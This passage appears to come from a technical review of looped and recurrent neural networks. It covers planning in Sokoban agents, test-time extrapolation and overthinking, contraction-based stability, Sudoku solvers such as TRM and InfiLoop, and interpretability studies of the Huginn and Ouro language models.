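Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts from scratch, and it beat a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps. Its thoughts contained several possible next vertices at once, even though the training examples showed only the best route. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified model. During training, the preference for links that start from vertices in the current thought grows, then levels off. This limit keeps attention spread over several branches, whereas continued growth would make it settle on one.

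Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch. Their fine-tuned models hardly needed the continuous thoughts. Pretrained models given continuous thoughts without further training collapsed the mixture into a single token, because they had already been trained to settle on one. In the models trained from scratch, success depended on the number of dimensions in the vectors rather than the number of layers, which fits the construction's need for enough space to hold the mixture. So small networks trained for graph search do use superposition, but there is little reason to think that Coconut's language models did.

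### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest case of learned planning comes from game-playing agents that aren't transformers. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on this game using only rewards, without giving them rules to simulate moves with or a search procedure.

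Their best agent, called DRC (short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory shaped like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Its convolutional layers update each square from its neighbours. Three such layers run three times before every move, which gives nine layer applications in sequence, and the memory carries over to the next move. After a billion training steps, the agents solved these shares of new levels from the easiest set:

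| Network | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| DRC, three layers run three times | 99% |
| Large convolutional network without recurrence (ResNet) | 96% |
| Agent that simulates moves with a learned model | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory | 74% |
| Network built to imitate a planning algorithm | 56% |

Guez and colleagues also made the agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, giving it time to compute before acting. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve when made to wait.

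Repeating the same layers wasn't essential to this success. On the medium levels, an agent with nine different layers, each run once per move, learned more slowly but eventually solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for the agent with three layers run three times. The nine-layer agent had more weights, and it also carried its memory from move to move.

### Reading and changing the agent's plans

An agent that does better after more thinking might be planning, but a complicated set of heuristics might also improve with time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the internals of a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

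The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's hidden state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time, and some changed when an obstacle blocked the agent's first plan. When the agent had to wait five steps, the plan became steadily more accurate.

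Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent used these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They tried to make the agent choose the long route by adding the probes' directions to the hidden state. This worked in 90% to 99% of levels for the agent's own route, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for the box. Random changes of similar size worked in about 30% of the agent-route levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels. The hidden plans therefore influence what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates them is weaker, since it consists mostly of examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one.

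Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Changing the plan for a box had the intended effect 49% of the time. This rose to 83% when they counted a success in any of the three alternative directions that didn't obviously ruin the level. Six extra thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%.

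The agent also took extra steps to plan without being forced to. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every move lowered its score. During these detours, its plan grew by 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at other times. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving, it often stood still instead of circling.

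They nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the agent wasn't searching. They found no value attached to each plan, and the levels where thinking helped most weren't those where a standard search program examined the most positions.

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers revised this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the weights build a plan. Parts of the hidden state each act as a map for a single direction, so a high value on a square in the "right" map predicts that the agent will push a box right from there. Small filters start routes beside boxes and targets, and other filters extend them a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the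 other.

Experiments supported this account. Repeatedly erasing the maps' memory of earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 58%, compared with 11% for erasing the other channels' memory. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, then only one remained. When the researchers cut the connections between the two competing maps, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other agents, and argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

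These results carry over to looped transformers only in part. They show that training on rewards alone can turn repeated computation into planning, and that a network can use extra repetitions to improve a plan it has already started. But Sokoban suits a convolutional network unusually well, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and filters covering only neighbouring squares can extend a route one square at a time. A transformer given a description of a problem has to build such a map itself. The DRC agents also trained on one game for up to a billion steps, while language models learn mostly by predicting text. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent ResNet agent too, so recurrence may make planning easier to learn without being necessary for it.

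### Finding a route and choosing one

Path merging and superposition find what can be reached from a starting point without comparing routes. In Saparov and colleagues' task, any first step on any route to the goal counts as correct, so the model only has to check which neighbours of the start have the goal in their sets. In Zhu, Hao and colleagues' task, the model spreads out from the start and then checks which of two candidates it has reached. Both models use the goal to pick an answer, but neither has to decide which of two workable routes is better. Kohli and colleagues' models have no alternatives to compare.

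Requiring the shortest route, as in the mazes given to HRM and TRM, doesn't settle the question either. If a search spreads by one square per step, the shortest route reaches the goal first, and the network can keep it without comparing lengths. The Sokoban agent seems to take short routes for this reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its maps don't record a route's length, and they made the agent take the longer of two routes by exploiting the order in which routes connect.

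Sokoban requires more than this when boxes get in each other's way. A push can bring one box to its target but leave another permanently stuck, so finding a route for each box separately isn't enough. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without that thinking. Six steps of thinking prevented this mistake. Together with the competition between routes, this is the best evidence here that a trained network compares options by their consequences, though the network is convolutional rather than a looped transformer.

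## Do these models solve harder problems when they run for longer?

Extra thinking time helped the Sokoban agent on levels much like those it had trained on. A stricter test is to train a network on easy problems with few loops, then give it harder problems and more loops without changing its weights. A network that has learned a general procedure should solve them by repeating it. If it has only learned a routine tuned to its trained number of loops, running longer should either not help or make its answers worse. *DART* (2026) lists two ways to make a problem harder: increase its size or give less information, for example by removing clues from a Sudoku.

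### From small problems to large ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia et al., 2021) ran this test on convolutional networks that repeat a block of four layers. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam et al., 2022) tested a much larger jump in difficulty.

| Problem | Training | Test in 2021 | Test in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 40 and 44 bits | 512 bits |
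| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13 | 59 × 59, and some of 201 × 201 |
| Chess puzzles | The 600,000 easiest | 100,000 harder ones | Numbers 700,000 to 1.1 million in order of difficulty |

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks with ten loops on the prefix-sum task, where each output bit is 1 if the input up to that point contains an odd number of ones, so 1001 becomes 1110. With ten loops at test time, the networks got 31% of the 40-bit strings right, compared with 25% for networks with equally many separate layers. With more loops, the recurrent networks got over 90% right. On mazes, networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger test set, and five more loops raised this to over 70%.

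The outputs at each loop show that one of these networks settled the bits of a string in order from the start, finishing a 40-bit string in 11 loops. This method settles about four bits per loop and is slower than the doubling method that a deep network could use. At that pace, a 512-bit string would take about 140 loops, many more than the network had trained with.

### Overthinking and two repairs

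The 2021 networks could not run for that long without their outputs getting worse, a problem Bansal and colleagues identified and called overthinking. When a network ran for far more loops than in training, it could even lose an answer it had already found. The problem was less visible in the 2021 results because Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the loop at which the network was most confident.

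One repair was input injection, which gave the network back any part of the problem that its hidden state had lost.

The other repair was a loss that rewards progress from any state. With a limit of 30 loops, the training program picks a random number n from 0 to 29 and a random number k from 1 to 30 − n. The network runs n loops with backpropagation switched off, then k more with it on, and training compares the result with the correct answer. If n is 12 and k is 7, the network has to improve on whatever it had after 12 loops, including any errors it had made. It also can't learn a trick for, say, the fifth loop, because the loop that training treats as the fifth may really be the seventeenth. The full loss is

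loss = (1 − α) × loss after 30 loops + α × loss after n + k loops

For prefix sums, Bansal and colleagues set α to 1, which leaves only the progress term.

With both repairs, the networks could run for thousands of loops without deteriorating. Those trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved most of the 201 × 201 mazes, which have about 500 times the area. But mazes, like Sokoban, suit convolutional networks because a rule about neighbouring squares works on a grid of any size.

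Transformers can also extrapolate in this way. Fan, Du and colleagues showed in 2024 that looped transformers could handle inputs longer than those in training if they ran more loops as the inputs grew. Kohli and colleagues' looped transformers also used more loops to handle longer chains of facts than those in training.

Path independence may explain when running a model for longer helps it solve harder problems. A network is path independent if it reaches the same end state for a given problem wherever it starts. Anil and colleagues identified this property in 2022 and, according to Labovich (2026) in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, found that it improved reasoning on a wide range of problems. It is easy to test by starting the network from several different states and checking whether the answers agree.

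### When are extra loops safe?

Suppose that one loop always brings two states closer together. If R is the looped block, e the injected input, and s and s′ any two states, this means

distance between R(e, s) and R(e, s′) ≤ c × distance between s and s′

for some factor c below 1. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction, and a classic theorem says that it has exactly one fixed point for each input. The distance from that fixed point shrinks at least geometrically:

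distance after t loops ≤ cᵗ × distance at the start

When the state converges to a fixed point, more loops can only bring it closer to that point. Overthinking, where extra loops turn a right answer into a wrong one, is therefore impossible if the fixed point holds the right answer.

In a simple example, the network's state is a single number, s, and each loop replaces s with 0.9s + x, where x is the input. The fixed point is 10x, and each loop multiplies the distance to it by 0.9. The last column leaves out the injection, so the input only sets the starting state and each loop multiplies the state by 0.9.

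| Loops | Input 1, starting at 0 | Input 1, starting at 30 | Input 1, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 16.97 | 0.35 |
| 44 | 9.90 | 10.19 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Both runs with injection end at 10, so the procedure is path independent. An input of 2 would take them to 20. Without injection, every input ends at 0. The factor of 0.9 shrinks an initial error to 1% of its size after 44 loops, whereas a factor of 1.1 would make it 66 times as large.

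Labovich proves a more general version of this contrast. Under mild assumptions, a looped network without input injection has only isolated fixed points, which its weights determine in advance. The input can at most select one of them, and it is hard to train the network to select well because the input's influence on the final state fades as the state settles. With injection, the fixed point can move as the input changes.

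Labovich also measured the shrink factor in small looped transformers trained on Sudoku. Where the state settled, each loop in the long run shrank a small disturbance to between 0.89 and 0.97 of its size. At a factor of 0.96, the 30 loops used in training would leave 29% of the initial error and reaching 1% would take 113 loops, so extra loops may be necessary as well as safe.

In the networks that rescaled the state after every loop, the shrinking depended on the rescaling. Removing it from one settled network raised the factor from 0.96 to 5.59. But some networks without rescaling also settled, with factors between 0.93 and 0.97.

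Real networks, however, shrink disturbances near particular fixed points but not everywhere, and different starting states may lead to different fixed points. A stable fixed point can also be a wrong answer. One of Labovich's configurations settled to a fixed point on four of the five puzzles measured, but solved none of the puzzles in the hard test set.

A loop can also settle without being a contraction. *Proximal Targets* (2026) trains a network to revise draft solutions and finds that it converges because its training targets are fixed points, even though the map as a whole doesn't shrink distances. Training a network to leave correct answers unchanged may matter more than a small shrink factor.

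### What a settled state forgets

A contraction is reliable because the influence of its starting state fades with each loop, but everything else in the state fades at the same rate. Suppose a network solving a Sudoku guesses a 5 in some cell and reaches a contradiction 60 loops later. To backtrack, it needs a record of where it guessed and what it has already ruled out. With a shrink factor of 0.9, only 0.2% of a record written 60 loops earlier would survive, unless later loops kept recomputing it from the input.

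Some procedures avoid this problem because their partial results are part of the final answer. For example, a network that marks every vertex reachable from a starting point can keep adding marks until none are left to add, and the finished set is a fixed point. But if the network never removes a mark, it also keeps any false ones, so a network that searches has to be selective about which partial results it keeps.

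One compromise is to keep the factor close to 1, so that information fades slowly. Another is to give the network several fixed points, so that its state can stay near a promising draft until something pushes it away. Input injection may have a drawback here too, as Huang, Shi and colleagues suspect that it lowers maths scores by pulling the state back towards the question. It also lowered their score on competition maths when all the layers looped, though only by 1.6 points.

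*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in one-layer looped transformers trained to add four-digit numbers. When the network rescaled only each layer's input, information passed freely from loop to loop, but the state kept growing until the answers collapsed. Rescaling the whole state kept it within bounds, but it then tended to settle at a useless value. Adding separate entry and exit layers made little difference.

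### Puzzle networks that run for thousands of steps

Labovich's experiments come closest to the original test. Each network was a one-layer transformer that trained with at most 30 loops and then ran for 500. Labovich trained the networks on 32-bit prefix sums and tested them on 512-bit ones. The chess puzzles were rated below 1,600 in training and between 1,600 and 2,000 in testing. For Sudoku, Labovich measured difficulty by how often a standard solver had to backtrack, then trained on puzzles from the easiest 80% and tested on the rest.

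On prefix sums, the best networks with input injection solved nearly all of the long strings, while those without it solved none. Averaged over ten training runs, the best design that rescaled the state after each loop beat the best one that didn't by 13 points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess. So stability helped with harder problems, but even a stable network failed on most of the difficult Sudoku puzzles. In the runs for which Labovich measured the shrink factor, the best network solved 37% of them.

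Two other studies ran models for many more steps on Sudoku-Extreme, the set of very hard puzzles used to test TRM and HRM. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) first compared repeated layers with separate ones. A network with 42 separate blocks solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but 2.6% of new ones. A network that ran two blocks 21 times each had about the same training score but solved 32.6% of new puzzles. Repetition seems to make it harder for a network to memorise answers and easier for it to learn a procedure.

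To make a network like TRM less dependent on its path, they then started each training puzzle from a random state and added a little noise at every step. The network trains with at most 16 rounds of 42 layer applications each. Running it for 64 rounds raised its Sudoku score from 86.4% to 93.0%, and its maze score from 82.2% to 88.9%.

The paper's headline Sudoku figure of 99.8% also requires 128 separate runs from different random starts. The program keeps the answer from the run whose state changed least at the end. The runs total about 344,000 layer applications per puzzle, but no single chain is longer than 2,688, so the last seven percentage points come from trying many starts, not from greater depth. Choosing the most settled run works only after the special training. In the original TRM, a settled state could easily be wrong, and a majority vote sometimes did better.

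Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied how TRM loses correct answers. In their test, its accuracy peaked at 62.2% of puzzles after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1% by 1,872. Over 36 further updates, TRM lost 19.7% of the solutions it had reached within the first 36. When they changed its state by one part in ten thousand, the state followed a completely different course within 12 updates. Small disturbances therefore roughly doubled at each update, whereas a contraction would shrink them.

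They blame the fact that each loop replaces the old state entirely, so a single bad update can wipe out good work. Their network, InfiLoop, has 7 million parameters and moves only part of the way towards each new output z:

h(new) = h(old) + γ × (z − h(old))

γ = w / (βD + w)

Here h is the state that passes to the next loop, w is the weight that a small learned scorer gives to the new output, and D is the accumulated weight of earlier outputs. The factor β, which is below 1, reduces the influence of older outputs. A high-scoring output can replace most of the state, while a low-scoring one changes it little. The network stores only a running total, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops.

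If every output received the same score, γ would settle at 0.56. In the trained network, γ averaged about 0.40 while a puzzle was unsolved, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the solution, and then returned to 0.56. The scorer had learned to score correct boards much higher than wrong ones without being given labels for either. On puzzles that both TRM and InfiLoop solved within 36 updates, InfiLoop kept every solution. Training InfiLoop without the scorer lowered its accuracy from 90.9% to 84.1%, so slowing down the updates was not enough by itself. The network seems to have the selective memory that search needs, but these results don't show that it compares alternative solutions.

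The table shows how accuracy grew with depth in a single run of each network. The two studies used different samples of test puzzles (the first used Sudoku-Lite), so the columns don't show which network is better.

| Layer applications, Equilibrium Reasoner | Solved | Layer applications, InfiLoop | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 672 | 84.3% | 936 | 86.5% |
| 2,688 | 90.9% | 1,872 | 90.9% |
| 10,752 | 94.6% | 3,744 | 92.4% |
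| 43,008 | 96.1% | 24,960 | 92.7% |

InfiLoop keeps improving past 20,000 steps, as Li, Muhtar and colleagues claim, but the last increase is only about 0.3 points and took almost seven times the computation. Its best reported score, 97.9%, comes from another comparison, in which each system used its own test procedure, so the depth curve doesn't explain it. Their results for TRM are hard to reconcile, because it reached 83.7% at 24,960 layer applications in the depth experiment but was supposedly declining at 1,872. A related network in *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) solved 95.1% of the full 422,786-puzzle test set, with a limit of 35,000 steps per puzzle.

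Most puzzles need far fewer steps than this. When Huang, Geng and Kolter let their network stop by itself, with a limit of 1,024 rounds, it used 59 on average and still solved 95.3% of the puzzles. A few difficult puzzles account for most of the long runs. This is good evidence that the network can use extra depth when a problem requires it, even at 64 times the number of rounds used in training.

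But this is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the earlier maze results, because both networks were trained and tested on puzzles from the same collection, so the test puzzles were no harder overall than the training ones. More steps let the networks finish puzzles similar to those they had trained on. Only Labovich's Sudoku experiment deliberately kept the hard puzzles out of training, and its scores were far lower.

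### Language models beyond their trained depth

Huginn's scores had mostly levelled off by 32 loops, about the average during its training, and Labovich notes that its performance plateaus beyond the loop counts it was trained on. Input injection and varied loop counts probably help Huginn stay stable, but stability alone doesn't make additional loops useful.

Ouro gets worse when it runs for longer. Yang, Han and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which normally uses four loops, with two, four and eight loops on five sets of maths problems. They also fine-tuned two copies of it on 400,000 maths problems, one in the ordinary way and one with a method they call STARS. The table gives average scores.

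| Loops | Ouro | Ordinary fine-tuning | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 55.1% | 53.0% | 65.6% |

On GSM8K alone, the original model's score fell from 75.2% with four loops to 58.2% with eight. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the average score at four loops but made the drop steeper.

STARS is meant to make each loop shrink small changes to the state, as the contraction argument requires. During training, it estimates the direction in which a loop stretches these changes the most and penalizes that stretching. Calculating a loop's effect on every part of the state would take far too much computation, so it uses a single rough estimate for each example. It also varies the number of loops randomly from 1 to 16.

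This worked on the small addition networks, which got every sum right however many loops they ran. The sums were never longer than those in training, though, so they didn't require the extra loops. On the maths problems, STARS reduced the damage from extra loops, but its average score still fell by almost nine points between four loops and eight, even though its training had included runs of eight loops and more. Unfamiliar loop counts therefore can't fully explain overthinking in Ouro.

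Part of the trouble may be that most tokens don't need another loop. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into Ouro-style and Huginn-style models and measured how extra loops changed each token's prediction. In the Ouro-style model, a second loop made practically no difference to the prediction for 52% of tokens and worsened it for 22%. In the Huginn-style model, two extra loops made no difference to the prediction for 34% of tokens and worsened it for 16%. Both models ran at the loop counts they were trained with, so some overthinking happens even at those counts.

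You et al. trained models to choose which tokens get more loops, with a separate model for each limit on the number of loops. The advantage over a standard model on competition maths grew from 2.8 points with a limit of two loops to 3.9 points with a limit of eight. This shows that models can be trained to make use of more loops, but it doesn't show that a finished model improves when it runs for longer.

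### Why puzzles may extrapolate better than text

When a looped network solves a Sudoku, the correct grid is a clear stopping point. It is the same at every loop, so training can teach the network to leave it unchanged once it gets there. The rules also stay the same, so a digit repeated within a row is wrong at loop 5 and at loop 5,000. Harder puzzles often need more rounds of the same deductions, which more loops provide.

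Predicting text has less of this structure. Many tokens depend on facts or habits of language, and repeating the model's layers won't supply a fact that its weights lack. Measurements by You and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains few tokens that clearly benefit from long computation. Training therefore does little to teach the model a step that it could usefully repeat hundreds of times.

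Small errors also add up when a model writes out its solution, whereas a puzzle network can correct any cell in a later round. Suppose that a maths solution is 200 tokens long and that one bad token ruins it. Spoiling one token in 800 would then lower a score from 75% to 58%, a drop the size of Ouro's on GSM8K. This is only a rough illustration, because real models can sometimes recover from a bad token, but it shows how a loop that is almost stable can still lower scores a lot.

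Having a single correct answer also helps. Huang, Geng and Kolter rebuilt their mazes so that each had only one shortest route, because otherwise a network could find a good route and still be marked wrong. *Proximal Targets* avoids this problem for Sudokus with so few clues that they have more than 10,000 solutions. A conventional solver starts from the network's current draft, and the solution it finds becomes the target for the next pass. In one example, the solver would have changed 54 cells in the first draft, then 21, 8 and finally none in later drafts. Because the target moves towards the network's own draft, the network can still settle on a fixed point. Open-ended text also has many acceptable continuations, but no solver can find the nearest good one.

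These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the task, because the puzzle networks and the language models also differ in size, training and architecture. Ouro, for example, lacks the input injection that the puzzle networks have. Regardless of these differences, puzzles have a practical advantage because a program can quickly check a finished Sudoku and stop at the first valid grid. This would have saved the solutions that TRM found and then lost. For most text, no such check exists, so the model has to rely on a halting rule that may be wrong.

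## What do the loops of language models compute?

Running Huginn or Ouro for more loops than in training adds little or makes the answers worse. Within the normal number, the loops could carry out successive reasoning steps or refine a single guess. Asked for 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps might find 6 in one loop and use it to find 7 in a later one. If the model refines a guess instead, 7 would already be the most likely answer after the first loop, and later loops would only make it more certain. The small models that Shapiro and Kohli and colleagues trained to follow chains took successive steps. For language models trained on ordinary text, most of the evidence points to refinement, although an intermediate step does appear on some questions.

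### Reading and editing hidden states

The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens, which passes the state through the model's output layer as if it were the final state and shows which tokens score highest. Researchers also use probes, as they did with the Sokoban agents. Both methods can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the state. For example, they might replace the part that represents one country with the part that represents another, then check whether the answer changes to match.

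### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and prompted it to answer without writing any steps. They ran it for 16 loops and tracked how highly each loop's hidden state ranked the intermediate and final results among all possible tokens. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have risen in the ranking before the final result.

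Huginn got only 19% of the 2,000 sums right. Lu and colleagues kept 67 that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. On these, both results rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result was generally ahead. In most examples the order reversed around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that Huginn might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they didn't test this.

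Lu and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they decoded Huginn's states. The logit lens decoded the output of the last of Huginn's four looped layers into words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When they passed the same output through Huginn's exit layers before decoding it, they got digits. For the first looped layer, the logit lens gave digits and the exit layers gave words such as "answer". An intermediate result could therefore be present in a form that neither method can read, and Lu and colleagues don't rule this out. The 67 sums were also very easy, so Huginn may have recalled some of the answers without calculating them.

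Without written steps, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written steps, it solved 0% with one loop, but with 64 loops it solved 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under more lenient scoring. The loops therefore clearly matter when Huginn writes out its reasoning. They seem to help it write each step correctly, but they can't replace the steps.

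### A riddle that takes Ouro two loops

The logit lens assumes that a state in the middle of the network has the same format as the final one. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a method that doesn't need this assumption. They measured how a small change in the hidden state h at one layer affects the state at a later point, such as the end of the loop, and averaged this effect over 1,000 passages of text. The average is a matrix J, which translates the earlier state into the format of the later one:

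reading of h = output layer (J × h)

They applied this to the larger Ouro model with the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first loop, the readable words were "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, appeared in the second loop and remained through the fourth. Other prompts took different numbers of loops. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranked first by the end of the first loop, perhaps because the tower is in Paris. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second loop, but the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

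The boot riddle is the kind of evidence that Lu and colleagues looked for in Huginn and didn't find. But it is a single example, and one loop of this Ouro model has 48 layers, enough for several reasoning steps. The number of loops a question takes is therefore only a rough guide to the number of steps.

Wang and Reid also tested whether Ouro uses such intermediate concepts. In 192 trials, they replaced the concept that an answer depended on with another of the same kind, and counted a success when the answer changed to match. For example, if they replaced Italy with Japan in a question about currency, the answer "yen" would count as a success.

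| Ouro loops edited | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

The same edit worked 42% of the time in a standard Qwen model with ten times as many parameters. Ouro therefore uses these concepts to reach its answers. In Huginn the edit worked only 13% of the time, but Huginn also got fewer than half of the unedited questions right, so this is weak evidence about how it reasons.

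### Working out the answer again

When Wang and Reid edited a single loop, the reason for failure depended on which loop they edited. In failed edits to the second loop, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that loop but had fallen to 44th by the end of the fourth, and the original answer was back in first place. The later loops had recomputed the original concept from the prompt. In failed edits to the fourth loop, the original answer already ranked first and the edit was too weak to displace it.

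Deleting information gave a similar result. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept from Ouro's second loop, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they removed the ten most prominent concepts at each layer and position, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct. In a control experiment, removing ten random concepts left at least 87% of the answers correct. Ouro can evidently restore one missing concept from what remains, but not most of the concepts at once.

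Huginn depends even more on the prompt, which it receives again at every loop. Wang and Reid took pairs of prompts that differed in one word and switched the injected input from one to the other partway through the computation. In all 30 tests, Huginn gave the answer to the new prompt, even when the switch came at loop 12 of 16. The new answer ranked near first within about four loops, and the old one faded within about two. So on these short questions, Huginn could use the last few loops to replace whatever the first dozen had produced. Such a short memory could make it hard to backtrack in a search.

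*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) found that each loop repeats some or all of the stages of processing in a standard transformer. In a standard transformer, some layers mainly gather information from other tokens, some in the middle tend to build a representation of the content, and the last ones turn it into a prediction. Each loop of Ouro goes through a similar full sequence, and its early layers first convert the previous loop's prediction back into a more general form. In a Llama model converted to loop its middle layers, the loops repeat only the middle stages, because the layers before and after the loop handle the rest.

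The later passes still contribute despite this repetition. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that looped models rely more on their late layers than standard models do. Blayney and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer to science questions from Huginn's hidden state, and the probes' accuracy rose for about ten loops before levelling off.

Loops that repeat the same operation could still be carrying out successive steps of a computation. A network following a chain of pointers, for example, does the same lookup each time with a different address. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* finds that attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, keep their roles from loop to loop in all eight models it examines. A head with a fixed role could still look up something new in each loop if the hidden state directing it had changed.

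### How quickly the loops settle

The same study measures how many loops it takes for each token to be decided, meaning that the most likely token doesn't change in any later loop. In six of the eight models, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the model's answers were decided after the first loop. Huginn was slower, with 33% decided after one loop and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

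The leading token changed about as often on hard maths problems as on easy ones, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels. This is evidence against the idea that these models use their loops to think harder about difficult problems, but the models were writing out their solutions, so a harder problem may need a longer solution made of equally easy tokens. An average over all tokens could also hide a few where the loops matter a lot. In arithmetic, Huginn's leading token did change more often as the numbers grew longer, from 1.3 times per token with one digit to 1.7 with three.

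In Ouro and two of the other models, 73% to 88% of the total change in a token's probabilities came after the token was decided. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) explains how scores can change so much without affecting the choice. If three options have scores of 5, 4 and 1, a loop that adds 2 to all of them leaves their order unchanged, and so does one that adds 2 only to the last. For each multiple-choice question, Luo and Yu compared two ways of telling, in hindsight, when the answer was safe from change. One measured only how much the differences between scores would still change, and the other also took into account which options gained. In Huginn and the smaller Ouro model, the second method identified a safe answer earlier, by 22% to 34% of the total number of loops. These results come from only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks, but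 in any model, scores can change a lot without bringing the answer closer to changing.

The movement of the hidden state also looks like refinement. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 with three separate looped blocks and measured each loop's update, which is the difference between the state after the loop and the state before it:

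Δₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ

The updates became much smaller within 5 to 10 loops, but they kept changing direction. Late in training, the cosine of the angle between successive updates settled between about 0.5 and 0.65, so the direction changed by about 50 to 60 degrees at each loop. The state therefore follows a tightening curve, while the moves from one looped block to the next are larger.

A rule that only checks whether updates are small can stop a looped model too early, while the updates are still changing direction. Pappone and colleagues instead stop the model when the difference between consecutive updates, Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁, stays small for two loops in a row. With a looser threshold, this rule cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and hardly affected prediction quality, so the skipped loops had contributed little.

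The contraction argument also predicts that updates shrink near a fixed point. But a small change in the hidden state can turn a 6 into a 7, so we can't infer much about an update's meaning from its size. Pappone and colleagues studied one small model trained on 300 million tokens, and they didn't test it on reasoning problems. Larger models don't all behave this way. When Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 loops, Huginn and two others quickly approached fixed points, but Ouro kept drifting. Huang and colleagues found that even in Huginn, tokens settle after different numbers of loops, and later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones.

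### Contrasting the first loop with the last

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, turned the difference between early and late loops into a way of choosing tokens. Their method, LoopCD, needs no training. It compares each token's score after the first loop with its score after the last, then moves the score further in the same direction:

new score = last score + ω × (last score − first score)

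Suppose token A scores 2.0 after both loops, while token B rises from 1.0 to 1.9. The model would normally choose A. With ω at 0.3, B's score becomes 1.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.17, and the model chooses B. One version of the method makes ω larger when the two leading tokens have similar probabilities.

This version raised the AIME 2024 score of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which its developers fine-tuned for written reasoning, from 61.88% to 73.33%. The model answered each of the test's 30 problems 16 times, so LoopCD added 55 correct answers out of 480. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 49.6% to 56.9%. On multiple-choice tests, the average gain was under two points for every model. A separate study, *LoopCD* (2026), whose method has the same name, also contrasts loops in Huginn and the smaller Ouro model.

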